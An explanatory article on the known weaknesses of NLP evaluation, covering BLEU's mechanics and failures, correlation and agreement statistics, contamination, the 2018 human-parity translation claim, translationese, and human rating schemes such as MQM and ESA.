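# Known drawbacks of benchmarks and metrics for summarisation, code generation, hate speech detection and machine translation

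## The four tasks and how their scores are made

Machine translation, summarisation, code generation and hate speech detection are tasks in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. A translation system turns a text from one language into another. A summariser shortens a document, a code generator writes a program from a description of what the program should do, and a hate speech detector labels posts as hateful or not hateful. Researchers used to build a separate system for each task, but a single large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can now do all four.

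People track progress on these tasks with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers, so anyone can run two systems on the same items and compare the results. The metric is the formula, or sometimes the model, that turns a system's output into a number.

### What a good answer is

A sentence has many good translations. "Il pleut des cordes" can become "it's pouring" or "it's raining hard", and both are correct. Summaries can vary even more, because two competent editors will keep different facts from the same article. Raters can also find it harder to agree about a summary than about a translation. *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports agreement among raters of about 0.88 or higher on each of four qualities of machine translations, but 0.68 on the clarity of summaries. The index it uses reaches 1 when all raters give the same score.

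Coding tasks also have many good answers, since many different programs can sort a list. But a computer can run a program on chosen inputs and check the outputs, so nobody has to compare its text with a reference answer. Hidden tests are small programs, kept from the model, that do this checking and determine whether its code counts as correct. They check only the cases that somebody thought to include.

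In hate speech detection the answer is a single label, but choosing the right one takes judgement. Whether a slur in a joke between friends is hateful depends on who is reading, and two people may disagree about it even if both have read the post carefully. Most datasets still keep only one label per post, usually the one that most annotators chose.

### From collected items to a leaderboard

All four tasks are scored in the same way. People collect items and add something to compare the answers with, a metric makes the comparison, and a leaderboard (a public table of systems) ranks the results.

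| Task | Items | What people add | Usual metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | Sentences or passages | Reference translations | BLEU, or trained models such as COMET |
| Summarisation | Documents, often news articles | Reference summaries | ROUGE |
| Code generation | Descriptions of programming problems | Hidden tests | Share of problems whose tests all pass |
| Hate speech detection | Social media posts | Labels from annotators | F1 |

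BLEU and ROUGE count the n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words, that an output shares with a reference translation or summary written by a person. F1 combines the share of flagged posts that annotators labelled hateful with the share of those labelled hateful that the system flagged.

Problems can arise at every step. People who collect test items tend to take text that is easy to get, which may differ greatly from the text the system will be used on. A translator may write a clumsy reference, annotators may misread a post or honestly disagree about it, and a programmer may write tests that pass a broken program or fail a correct one. The metric may also reward the wrong thing. A formula that counts shared n-grams gives a correct translation a lower score if its words differ from those of the reference. Some researchers therefore replace the formula with an LLM judge, a large language model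 prompted to score or compare outputs in place of a human rater, but they then have to check the judge for biases of its own. A half-point gap on the leaderboard may be due to chance. Once a leaderboard matters, developers keep any technique that raises their score, whether or not it helps elsewhere.

### Testing the metric

Scores for code generation and hate speech detection are simple to calculate, and most of the debate is about the tests used for code and the labels used for hate speech. An overlap score for a translation or a summary is only an estimate of what a reader would think of it. Researchers check this estimate through meta-evaluation, in which they have people rate outputs from several systems, run the metric on the same outputs, and measure how well the two sets of scores agree. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has run a yearly contest of this kind for translation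 metrics since 2007.

Three correlation coefficients do most of this work. All of them run from −1 to 1. Pearson's r measures how close the points come to a straight line when one plots metric scores x against human scores y:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Spearman's ρ is the same calculation on ranks instead of raw scores. Kendall's τ is the number of system pairs that the metric and the raters put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs.

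The choice of correlation coefficient can matter a great deal. Suppose human raters give five systems average scores of 70, 71, 72, 73 and 90, and a metric gives them 33, 32, 31, 30 and 45. The metric ranks the first four systems in reverse order. Kendall's τ is −0.2 and Spearman's ρ is 0, yet Pearson's r is 0.95, because the fifth system is so far from the rest that a straight line fits the five points well. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) warns that, in the extreme case, a single outlier can make a strong correlation appear where there is none.

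The first four systems lie within three points of each other, so their order hardly matters, but a rank coefficient penalises the metric for misordering them as heavily as for a gross error. According to *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020), this is why WMT moved to Pearson for comparing systems in 2014. Human scores are also noisy, and *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) points out that repeating the same rating exercise could produce a different correlation. *Ties Matter* (2023) recommends reporting both Pearson and Kendall where both scale and order are important, which seems right.

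None of the coefficients helps much when there are few systems. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) reports Spearman correlations across three systems. With three systems and no ties, ρ can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, and a metric that ranked the systems at random would get a perfect correlation one time in six. The paper cautions against reading more into the figures than rank agreement.

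### Whole systems and single sentences

Researchers can make the comparison at two levels. At system level, they average each system's scores over the whole test set and compute one correlation across systems. At segment level, they look at single sentences or passages. One common method is to correlate the scores of the different systems' versions of each segment, then average the correlations. A metric can do well at system level and badly at segment level, mostly because of averaging.

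Suppose system A is truly 3 points better than system B on every sentence, on a 100-point scale, and the metric's score for any one translation is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 20 points. On a single sentence, A will score higher only about 54 times in 100. Over 1,000 sentences, the random errors nearly cancel. The typical error in a system's average falls to 20/√1000, or about 0.6 points, and A scores higher practically every time.

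Averaging over more sentences doesn't reduce a metric's bias. If the metric gives system B's wordy style a few extra points on every sentence, a longer test set only makes the wrong ranking look more certain. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) set this out formally in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* As the number of segments grows, the variance of a metric-only comparison falls, but the bias stays. Their remedy is to have people rate a small sample, run the metric on everything, and use the human ratings to correct the metric's scores. The share of human rating this saves is roughly the square of the correlation, across segments, between the difference in two systems' human ratings and the difference in their metric scores. A correlation of 0.4 would save about 16% of the work.

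Actual segment-level correlations are often no higher than that. On English–German data from WMT's 2024 contest, *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) found an average within-segment Pearson correlation of 0.42 for the best metric and 0.20 for BLEU. A control metric got 0.30, higher than BLEU, even though its only input was the translation, with no source text or reference to check the meaning against.

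Pooling all segments into one correlation introduces a different distortion. Another control used only the source text, so it gave every translation of a sentence the same score. It still reached a correlation of 0.26 on the pooled data, compared with 0.15 for BLEU, presumably because it tracked which sentences are hard, and everyone translates those worse.

Different kinds of metric can do best at system level and at segment level. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that metrics built on large language models led at system level in the 2025 contest, while simple baselines that compare the output with a reference led at segment level. The organisers called the segment-level result surprising and said it needed further analysis.

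### Agreement between annotators

Hate speech detection has no reference text, so its scores depend entirely on the labels, which are usually checked by seeing whether different annotators agree. Raw agreement is a poor measure of label quality when one label is rare.

Take two annotators who each mark 50 of 1,000 posts as hateful and have 20 of those posts in common. Each has 30 that the other left unmarked, and both left 920 alone. They agree on 940 posts, or 94%. But two people who marked 5% of posts at random would both say "not hateful" on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of posts and both say "hateful" on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, so chance alone gives 90.5%. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the annotators achieved:

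κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37

*Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a 2008 survey by Artstein and Poesio, defends the low kappa, even though the two annotators agree on 94% of posts. It shows that when one label is rare, kappa comes close to the proportion of one annotator's rare labels that the other annotator also gave. Here that proportion is 20 out of 50, or 0.4, and kappa is slightly lower. Reliability means being able to tell the categories apart, and these two annotators mostly don't find the same hateful posts.

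There is no settled standard for how much agreement is enough. Many computational linguists treat a value above 0.8 as good and one between 0.67 and 0.8 as enough for tentative conclusions, but on a looser scale from medical research, 0.37 would count as "fair". Artstein and Poesio describe choosing an adequate level as "little more than a black art". They also warn that high agreement cannot show that labels are correct, since two observers may share the same prejudice. This could well happen when people label hate speech.

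Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and in the example it also comes to about 0.37. It works with any number of annotators and with missing answers. It can also give larger disagreements more weight, so that on a five-point scale a 1 against a 5 lowers the score more than a 4 against a 5.

### Contamination, saturation and construct validity

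Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. The model's score may then reflect memory instead of skill. Contamination can happen without any intent to cheat, because developers train on text from the public web, which includes benchmark items. Closely related material or part of an answer can also make a score unreliable.

A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates good systems. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. To screen out benchmarks that didn't separate models well, they set aside any on which the normalised scores of the top and median models differed by less than 0.05, which removed four.

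Construct validity is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. The term comes from psychology, where researchers needed a way to defend tests of things like personality that nobody can observe directly. For example, a good score on multiple-choice medical exams does not show that a model has a doctor's expertise, because exams are a small part of what doctors do (Oxford Internet Institute, *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated*, 2025).

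Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) carried out the broadest survey of the problem, *Measuring what Matters*. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, published from 2018 to 2024, and narrowed these by keyword to 2,189. A language model then screened out clearly irrelevant papers, and 29 expert reviewers read the remaining 522 and kept 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models or substantially changed one. For each paper, a reviewer recorded what the benchmark was supposed to measure, which tasks and metrics it used, and what its creators claimed. Nearly every paper had at least one weakness.

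| Shortcoming | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No definition of what the benchmark measures | 21.8% |
| A definition, but a contested one | 47.8% of those with a definition |
| No complete real-world task | More than 90% |
| No statistical test or estimate of uncertainty | 84.0% |
| No evidence offered that the benchmark is valid | 46.6% |
| No comparison with benchmarks of similar abilities | 64.8% |

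The review also found LLM judges in 17.1% of the benchmarks, though only 3.1% relied on them alone. The figure on statistics matters most for leaderboard readers, because without an estimate of uncertainty nobody can tell a small lead from chance. The other figures are less reliable. On the 46 papers that two reviewers coded, their average agreement beyond chance was 0.52, below even the 0.67 that computational linguists accept for tentative conclusions. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper.

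Bean and colleagues judged benchmarks by reading about them, while Desai and colleagues compared how benchmarks rank models. They reasoned that two bias benchmarks should rank models in a similar order, and that this order should differ from the one on a reasoning benchmark. Often the rankings didn't follow this pattern. BBQ, a well-known bias benchmark, has items such as a passage in which Maria and John go to the gym together, followed by the question of who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly, and model rankings by accuracy on BBQ resembled rankings on reasoning benchmarks more than rankings on other bias benchmarks. Summarisation was an exception among the abilities they tested, because its benchmarks ranked models differently from those for knowledge or reasoning.

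Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests. They found that whether two benchmarks both used an LLM judge was a better predictor of how similarly they ranked models than whether they were supposed to measure the same thing.

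## Machine translation: the BLEU score

BLEU (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy) has been the standard metric for machine translation for most of the time since 2002, when Kishore Papineni and three colleagues introduced it. Human ratings were too slow and expensive to repeat each time a developer changed a system, so Papineni's group wanted a cheap score that would quickly "weed out bad ideas from good ideas". In their first tests, BLEU's ranking of Chinese-to-English systems correlated with human judgements, and the score separated human translations from machine ones.

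### How the score works

BLEU uses n-grams of one to four words. For each length n, the precision pₙ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Matches are clipped, so each n-gram counts at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. Without clipping, the output "the the the the the the the" would have perfect one-word precision against any reference containing "the". If the reference has "the" twice, clipping cuts the precision to 2/7.

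The score is the geometric mean of the four precisions, multiplied by a brevity penalty (BP):

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise

Here c is the length of the output and r the length of the reference. The penalty is needed because precision alone would reward a system for leaving out every uncertain word. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

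Suppose the reference is "the committee approved the budget on friday". Three possible outputs score as follows:

| Output | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the committee rejected the budget on friday | 6/7 | 4/6 | 2/5 | 1/4 | 1 | 49 |
| the budget on friday | 4/4 | 3/3 | 2/2 | 1/1 | 0.47 | 47 |
| on friday the panel passed the spending plan | 4/8 | 1/7 | 0/6 | 0/5 | 1 | 0 |

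The first output reverses the meaning and gets the highest score. The second leaves out who did what. The third is correct but scores 0, because it has no three-word sequence in common with the reference and a single zero makes the product zero. Smoothing replaces the zeros with small positive numbers. One common method counts the first missing match as half a match and the next as a quarter, which raises the correct sentence's score to about 13.

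This example is a little unfair to BLEU, because Papineni's group designed it for whole test sets with several references per sentence. BLEU adds up the matches over all sentences before dividing, so zeros almost never occur, and the hope is that accidents of wording even out. A second reference containing "panel" and "passed" would also have raised the correct translation's score considerably. But *Tangled up in BLEU* points out that researchers in recent years have used BLEU with only one reference.

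### Different translations, same score

The sentence with "rejected" would score 49 in any of six word orders. BLEU takes account of order only inside matching n-grams, so the sentence can be cut wherever two neighbouring words don't match the reference, and the pieces rearranged, without changing the score. "Rejected the budget on friday the committee" has the same four precisions. Replacing "rejected" with "banana" makes no difference either, because neither word is in the reference.

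In *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (2006), Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn calculated how many ways the words of a translation can be reordered without much change in its BLEU score. If an output has k words and b matching two-word n-grams, at least (k − b)! orderings score about as well. One example, from the 2005 evaluation run by NIST, the US standards agency, has 18 words and punctuation marks and 10 matching pairs, which gives 8! = 40,320 orderings. One of these begins "which will he was, when taken appeared calm". For some sentences the number was above 10⁷³.

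No system is designed to produce such scrambled sentences, and the number of reorderings with the same BLEU score shrinks as translations get closer to the reference. The criticism of how BLEU handles word choice has held up best. BLEU gives no credit for synonyms that the references lack, and it weights all words equally, so omitting "not" can lower the score no more than omitting "the".

The problem also occurs in real translations. One sentence in the 2005 evaluation was about an Iranian politician boycotting a conference. Two systems' translations had roughly similar numbers of matching n-grams, but only one made clear that he would not attend. Two judges gave that one 5 and 4 out of 5 for how much of the meaning it kept, and the other 3 and 2.

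BLEU can also rank whole systems in the wrong order. The Arabic–English entry that the judges ranked first in 2005 came sixth on BLEU. English speakers had produced it by choosing among machine translations of each phrase and editing the result. The other six entries in the comparison were statistical systems trained on the same data, and most were tuned to raise BLEU. In a linear fit, BLEU scores accounted for only 14% of the variation in the judges' ratings of meaning across all seven entries, but 87% when the human-assisted entry was left out.

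Callison-Burch and his co-authors then ran a test with no human editing. They compared Systran, a rule-based translation system, with two statistical French–English systems of their own. They trained the weaker of the two on 1/64 of the data and chose it because its BLEU score was close to Systran's but still higher. Three judges rated translations of 300 sentences and found Systran much better than its BLEU score implied. This is only one experiment with three systems, but both cases suggest that BLEU underrates systems that don't work like the others.

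### Agreement with human raters

Counterexamples show that BLEU can fail, but not how often. Reiter's 2018 paper *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations from 34 papers. The method came from medicine, where researchers test whether a stand-in measure such as viral load predicts how patients will do. Reiter counted a correlation of 0.85 or more as high and one between 0.70 and 0.85 as medium.

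Most of the correlations were medium or high for whole translation systems. They were poor for single texts and for systems that generate text other than translations, although researchers have used BLEU for many such tasks, and even to score computer code. If anything, the review's method favoured BLEU, because when a paper tried several versions of the metric and preferred none, Reiter kept the one that agreed best with human judgements.

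The variation between years is more worrying. The WMT contests reported a correlation for English–German news translation every year, and it was −0.43 in 2009, 0.83 in 2013, 0.22 in 2014 and 0.78 in 2016. Part of this variation may be due to WMT's change from Spearman to Pearson in 2014. *Tangled up in BLEU* suggests that the early values were also low because strong rule-based systems were still competing and tended to get low BLEU scores. Whatever the causes, one year's correlation was not a reliable guide to the next year's. Reiter also noted that none of the studies measured whether translations were useful to real users.

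An outlier can also make a correlation look too good, as in the earlier example of five systems. *Tangled up in BLEU* measured this effect on data from WMT's 2019 contest. It divides each system's distance from the median human score by 1.483 times the median of those distances, and counts any system with a result above 2.5 as an outlier. In the earlier example, the human scores were 70, 71, 72, 73 and 90, so the median is 72 and the distances are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 18, with a median of 1. The last system's result is about 12 and the others are below 1.4. Medians work better here than the mean and standard deviation, which the outlier would distort.

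The table shows Pearson correlations with human scores for BLEU and for ESIM, a trained neural metric, before and after removing the outliers.

| Language pair | Systems | BLEU, all | BLEU, outliers removed | ESIM, all | ESIM, outliers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 22 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| English–Kazakh | 11 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| German–English | 16 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
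| Gujarati–English | 11 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.99 |

On English–German, BLEU correlates with human judgements nearly as well as ESIM does until two obviously bad systems are removed. Without them, the correlation for a different implementation of BLEU fell from 0.92 to 0.42. The largest drop was for YiSi-2, a metric that compares the translation with the source text and uses no reference. Its correlation fell from 0.92 to −0.01, so nearly all of its apparent skill came from giving low scores to obviously bad systems.

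Removing outliers had the opposite effect for Gujarati–English. Most metrics had scored one poor system too highly, and removing it hid that error. The paper therefore advises against reporting only the correlation without outliers. With only 10 to 20 systems per language pair, small differences between these correlations mean little.

Most people use BLEU to judge whether one system is better than another. *Tangled up in BLEU* compared 1,362 pairs of systems. When the difference in BLEU was statistically significant but under 3 points, human ratings showed no significant difference for more than half of the pairs. Most papers at the time claimed gains of 1 or 2 points. When the difference was 3 to 5 points, human ratings showed no significant difference for about a quarter of the pairs. Both proportions probably make BLEU look somewhat worse than it is, because a larger set of ratings might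 have shown differences between some of these pairs. When BLEU showed no significant difference, raters still preferred one system about half the time.

A year later, Microsoft ran a much larger test. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021) used 2.3 million human ratings of sentences from 4,380 systems, covering 101 languages. Paid bilingual raters compared each translation with the source text, without seeing a reference that could influence them. The researchers counted how often a metric and the raters preferred the same system. Random guessing would match the raters 50% of the time.

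| Pairs of systems | Number of pairs | BLEU agrees with raters |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 3,344 | 74.6% |
| Raters' preference significant at the 0.05 level | 1,717 | 88.2% |
| Raters' preference significant at the 0.001 level | 1,176 | 94.6% |
| Significant at 0.05, transcripts of discussions only | 78 | 61.5% |

The first two rows imply that BLEU agreed with the raters on only about 60% of the pairs that the raters couldn't clearly separate. The raters' own preferences on those pairs may be due to chance, so the 88.2% figure for the clear pairs is a fairer summary of BLEU's performance. BLEU picked the worse system in about one clear pair in eight, and COMET, a trained metric, did so in about one in 29.

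The discussion row has few pairs, but it is a reason to be careful with text unlike news. Kocmi and colleagues also concluded that relying on BLEU alone had held back the development of better models and led to bad deployment decisions. They released the ratings and metric scores but not the translations, which are proprietary, so outsiders can check the percentages but can't test a new metric on the same data.

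### Settings that change the score

Papers that report BLEU often calculate it differently. Before counting n-grams, a program has to split the text into tokens (words and punctuation marks), and there are many ways to do this. "Rich-text" can be one token or two, and a full stop can be a separate token or part of the last word. Some researchers also convert everything to lower case.

Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, scored the output of a single system with several common settings. On German–English, the same translation got 31.2 with one way of splitting the text and 33.0 with another, a gap of 1.8 points. The average gap across 12 language directions was about 1 point, as large as many of the improvements that papers were reporting.

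The number of references has an even larger effect. One English–Finnish system scored 22.04 with one reference and 25.25 with two. Systems of the time often replaced rare words with a placeholder, and a researcher who accidentally did the same to the reference could inflate the score, because the placeholders would match each other. On English–Finnish, this raised the score from 22.2 to 25.4.

Post tried to find out which settings seven well-known papers had used and couldn't tell for four of them, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. The test data could also vary, because WMT's 2014 English–German test set exists in two versions, with 2,737 and 3,004 sentences, and many papers didn't specify which they had used.

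Post's remedy was SacreBLEU, a free program that downloads the test set, keeps the reference away from the user and does its own tokenisation. It also prints a line recording the settings that researchers can paste into their papers. This fixed much of the problem, and *TensorBLEU* (2025) still describes SacreBLEU as the gold standard for published scores.

SacreBLEU's default tokeniser can be wrong for unusual text. *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (2022) discusses glosses, which are written labels for signs and sometimes end in an asterisk. The tokeniser splits off the asterisks, and BLEU then counts them as matching words. One sentence scored 25.61 with the default tokeniser and 10.18 with tokenisation turned off.

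Reporting problems like these matter more when a paper has no other evidence. In *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), Benjamin Marie, Atsushi Fujita and Raphael Rubino manually reviewed 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 that had "MT" or "translation" in the title and compared at least two systems. Slator, a translation industry news site, reported that one of the main faults they identified was reliance on BLEU over all other automatic metrics. When researchers rely on one metric, differences in how they calculate it can decide which system looks best.

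### What BLEU is still used for

BLEU has practical advantages. It runs quickly on an ordinary computer, works for any language that has reference translations, and always gives the same result with the same settings. Developers can also see exactly which n-grams changed the score. A trained metric is harder to diagnose and may have picked up biases from its training data.

Even BLEU's early critics supported some uses of it. Callison-Burch and colleagues considered it suitable for tracking broad changes to one system and for comparing systems that work in similar ways, but objected to using it to compare very different kinds of systems. Reiter supported BLEU as a tool for developers but thought that papers shouldn't use it as their main evidence that a method works.

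The weak point in this defence is that successive versions of one system usually differ only a little, and BLEU is least reliable for small differences. Developers can use it to catch a bug that ruins the output or to confirm a big improvement, but not to decide whether a change worth half a point was a good idea. A developer who drops every change that fails to raise BLEU will also lose some good ones. Callison-Burch and his co-authors suspected that this had already happened in research on grammar and on words with several meanings, and suggested revisiting work that hadn't raised BLEU.

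Kocmi and colleagues advised researchers to stop using BLEU, and the organisers of WMT's 2022 metrics contest put "Stop using BLEU" in the title of their report. Among the alternatives that take little compute, chrF, which counts runs of characters, agreed with Microsoft's raters on 75.6% of all pairs, only one percentage point more than BLEU. So the case for replacing BLEU depends mainly on the trained metrics.

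Researchers still use BLEU, but now often report it alongside other measures. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), a study of translations from the ancient Greek medical writer Galen, reports BLEU as one of seven automatic metrics. At least two experts also marked the errors in each of the 60 translations and settled their disagreements. *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation* (2026), a study of the Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*, uses BLEU together with a trained metric, two LLM judges and human evaluators. Using BLEU this way seems sensible because readers can see where it disagrees with the experts.

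*TensorBLEU* is a fast version of BLEU that runs on graphics processors and scores each sentence separately while a model is still training. Reiter's review found that BLEU scores for single sentences agree poorly with human judgements, and computing them faster does not fix this.

Literary translation is probably the hardest test for BLEU. Translators of novels merge and split sentences, so an output sentence often has no matching reference sentence. *Exploring Document-Level Literary Machine Translation with Parallel Paragraphs from World Literature* (2022) tested BLEU and two other metrics on paragraphs from novels. None of them could reliably distinguish Google Translate's output from human translations, although expert translators clearly preferred the human versions.

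Maharianto (2026) reviews studies of literary translation by large language models. Seven of them report both overlap metrics and expert or reader judgements, and the two broadly agreed in only one, according to *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (Zamaraeva, Martínez and Gómez-Rodríguez, 2026). Seven studies are not many, and the result may not apply to news or technical manuals, where phrasing is less free. But Zamaraeva and colleagues also observe that current commercial models translate routine dialogue fluently. The remaining differences are increasingly in jokes, idioms and allusions, where a good translator is least likely to choose the same words as the reference.

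## Machine translation: test sets, reference translations and human raters

Researchers who measure how well BLEU agrees with people assume that the human ratings are correct, and they usually don't question the test sentences or the reference translations. All three can mislead. The best-known case began in March 2018, when a Microsoft team announced that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as people did.

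### The human parity claim

Hassan and colleagues (2018), in *Achieving Human Parity on Chinese to English News Translation*, tested their system on the 2,001 sentences of WMT's 2017 Chinese–English news test and paid for new human translations. Bilingual crowd workers saw one Chinese sentence and one English translation at a time, and scored the translation from 0 to 100 for how well it conveyed the meaning.

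The team defined parity as no significant difference between the ratings of a system's translations and those of human translations. They tested for it with the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which ranks all the ratings together and checks whether one group ranks higher than chance would explain. Microsoft's best system reached parity with the new human translations. Both scored well above WMT's reference translation, an early sign that an official reference can be poor.

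A test with few ratings can miss even a large gap between two systems, so finding no difference doesn't prove they are equal. But Hassan's team had more than 1,800 ratings per system. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error of the difference between two averages is 30 × √(2/1800), or 1 point, so the test would usually have detected a gap of 3 points. The problems were instead the choice of sentences, the way they were shown to the raters and the choice of raters.

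The team released its translations, so other researchers could rate them again. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, had professional translators compare the human and machine versions side by side and choose the better one. Some comparisons covered a single sentence and others a whole article. The translators judged adequacy (whether the translation kept the meaning) and fluency (whether the English read well) separately.

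| Judged on | Shown | Preferred human | Tie | Preferred machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Single sentences | 41% | 9% | 50% |
| Adequacy | Whole documents | 52% | 11% | 37% |
| Fluency | Single sentences | 51% | 17% | 32% |
| Fluency | Whole documents | 50% | 29% | 22% |

The first row roughly reproduces Microsoft's result, since the translators' small preference for the machine on the adequacy of single sentences is not statistically significant. On fluency, which Microsoft had not measured because it only collected ratings of meaning, the translators preferred the human version even when they rated single sentences. When they rated whole documents, they significantly preferred the human version on adequacy as well. Some errors only show up across sentences, such as when a system gives the same company three different names in three sentences that each look fine alone.

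### Translationese

About half of the Chinese source sentences in WMT's 2017 test set had been translated from English news by paid translators. Such text, which researchers call translationese, tends to have simpler vocabulary, spell things out more and keep traces of the original language's sentence structure.

Translationese makes a test easier because a Chinese sentence translated from English already has an English-like structure, so a system that translates it word by word will often produce something close to the original. Toral, Castilho, Hu and Way (2018) tested this effect in *Attaining the Unattainable?* by having professional translators and non-experts rank Microsoft's output, Google's output and the human translation. The human translation ranked significantly higher than Microsoft's on sentences originally written in Chinese, but there was no statistically significant difference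 between the two on sentences originally written in English. The professionals also agreed with each other more than the non-experts did, and distinguished the human translations from the machine ones more clearly.

Together the two studies refute the claim as a general statement about Chinese news. They support a narrower claim, that crowd workers couldn't tell the difference when they read isolated sentences, half of them translationese. WMT has since changed its test sets, and its 2025 contest used only source texts that people had originally written in the source language.

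Translationese can also affect the reference. A translator who keeps close to the source produces a reference with predictable wording, and an overlap metric such as BLEU then gives higher scores to systems that do the same.

### How raters score a translation

Hassan's team used direct assessment, the simplest of the common procedures. The rater reads the source and one translation, then moves a slider between 0 and 100. Some raters are stricter than others, so researchers often subtract the rater's average from each score and divide by the rater's standard deviation. A 70 from a rater who averages 50 with a standard deviation of 20 then counts the same as a 90 from one who averages 80 with a standard deviation of 10.

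Rating with a slider is quick but doesn't record the rater's reasons. In MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), an expert highlights each error in the translation, chooses a category such as mistranslation or grammar, and marks the error as minor or major. A formula then calculates the overall score. It assigns 1 point to a minor error and 5 to a major one, adds up the points in each segment and averages over segments. In the weights that most researchers use, a minor punctuation error counts for only 0.1 points, and a passage so bad that it isn't a translation at all counts for 25. Lower scores are better, though WMT reports them as negative numbers so that higher is better.

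The budget example shows how much this scoring can differ from BLEU. "The committee rejected the budget on friday" has one major error and loses 5 points, while "on friday the panel passed the spending plan" loses none. BLEU gave the first 49 and the second 0.

MQM is slow and needs trained raters. Error Span Annotation (ESA) is a compromise in which the rater highlights errors and marks each as minor or major, without categorising them, then scores the whole segment from 0 to 100 on a slider. Marking the errors first is meant to make the scores more consistent. In 2025, WMT used ESA for 14 of its 16 human-rated language pairs and MQM for the other two.

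Showing raters several translations at once may also make rating faster and more consistent. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, had professional translators rate ten English–Japanese translations of the same texts, with one to four on the screen at a time. With three on the screen, the time per segment fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the average difference between two raters' scores fell from 20 to 17 points. They found only a very small bias from putting a weak translation next to a strong one. A 17-point difference between raters is still large compared with the gap between leading systems, which may be 2 points.

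### Crowd workers and professionals

The choice of raters can reverse a ranking of systems. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag and colleagues (2021) had professional translators re-rate leading systems from the WMT 2020 contest using MQM, an error-annotation scheme. The translators could see the whole document, and the study collected about 100,000 segment ratings for English–German and Chinese–English.

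The English–German comparison covered seven machine systems and three human translations. The professional raters ranked the human translations in the top three places, and the best of them received a penalty of 0.75 points per segment, against 2.02 for the best machine system. WMT's crowd raters had ranked the same three first, fourth and last. The last-placed one was a paraphrase that linguists had written to sound less like a translation. The crowd raters seem to have preferred wording close to the source, as they would if they were matching words against the original. Some automatic metrics agreed with the professionals more closely than the crowd raters did, so researchers who had validated metrics against crowd scores may have rejected good ones.

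These systems date from 2020, and the gap between human and machine translation has since narrowed. The result about raters does not depend on that gap, and the choice of raters matters even more when two systems are close in quality.

### Test sets in the training data

Contamination is also a risk for translation tests, because WMT publishes its sources, references and ratings after each contest. Outsiders cannot easily measure the effect because they do not know exactly what data commercial models were trained on.

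In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit and colleagues (2025) measured how much scores rise when test items appear in the training data. They removed the test items from the training data, put some back in controlled amounts, and compared the scores of models they trained on each version. The models had 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns. Including both the source sentences and their translations raised BLEU by up to 30 points for the larger model. This was 2.5 times the inflation for the smaller model, presumably because larger models memorise more. Adding only the sources or only the translations had smaller and less consistent effects.

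Deliberate contamination inflated BLEU by up to 30 points, far more than the 1 or 2 that papers used to report as progress. BLEU is probably the metric that memorisation inflates most, since a model that reproduces the reference gets a perfect score. Accidental contamination of a real model could have a much weaker effect. The study gives a practical rule that training on a news article in one language is a much smaller problem than training on a published test set with its references.

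WMT uses recent text to reduce the chance that systems have seen the test set in training. The 2025 organisers took news from February 2025 and social media posts from March and April, shortly before the contest. This protects the contest but not anyone who reuses the test set a year later.

### Choosing harder texts

By 2025 the organisers were worried instead that ordinary news was close to saturated as a test. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) is subtitled "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets".

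The organisers selected hard texts with a model that predicts, from the source text alone, how well systems will translate it. They averaged its paragraph scores for each document, kept the documents with the lowest predicted translation quality and removed garbled ones by hand. For English news they collected only opinion pieces, which tend to have more complex language than reports of events. To save raters' time, they chose the half of the test set on which the systems' translations differed most.

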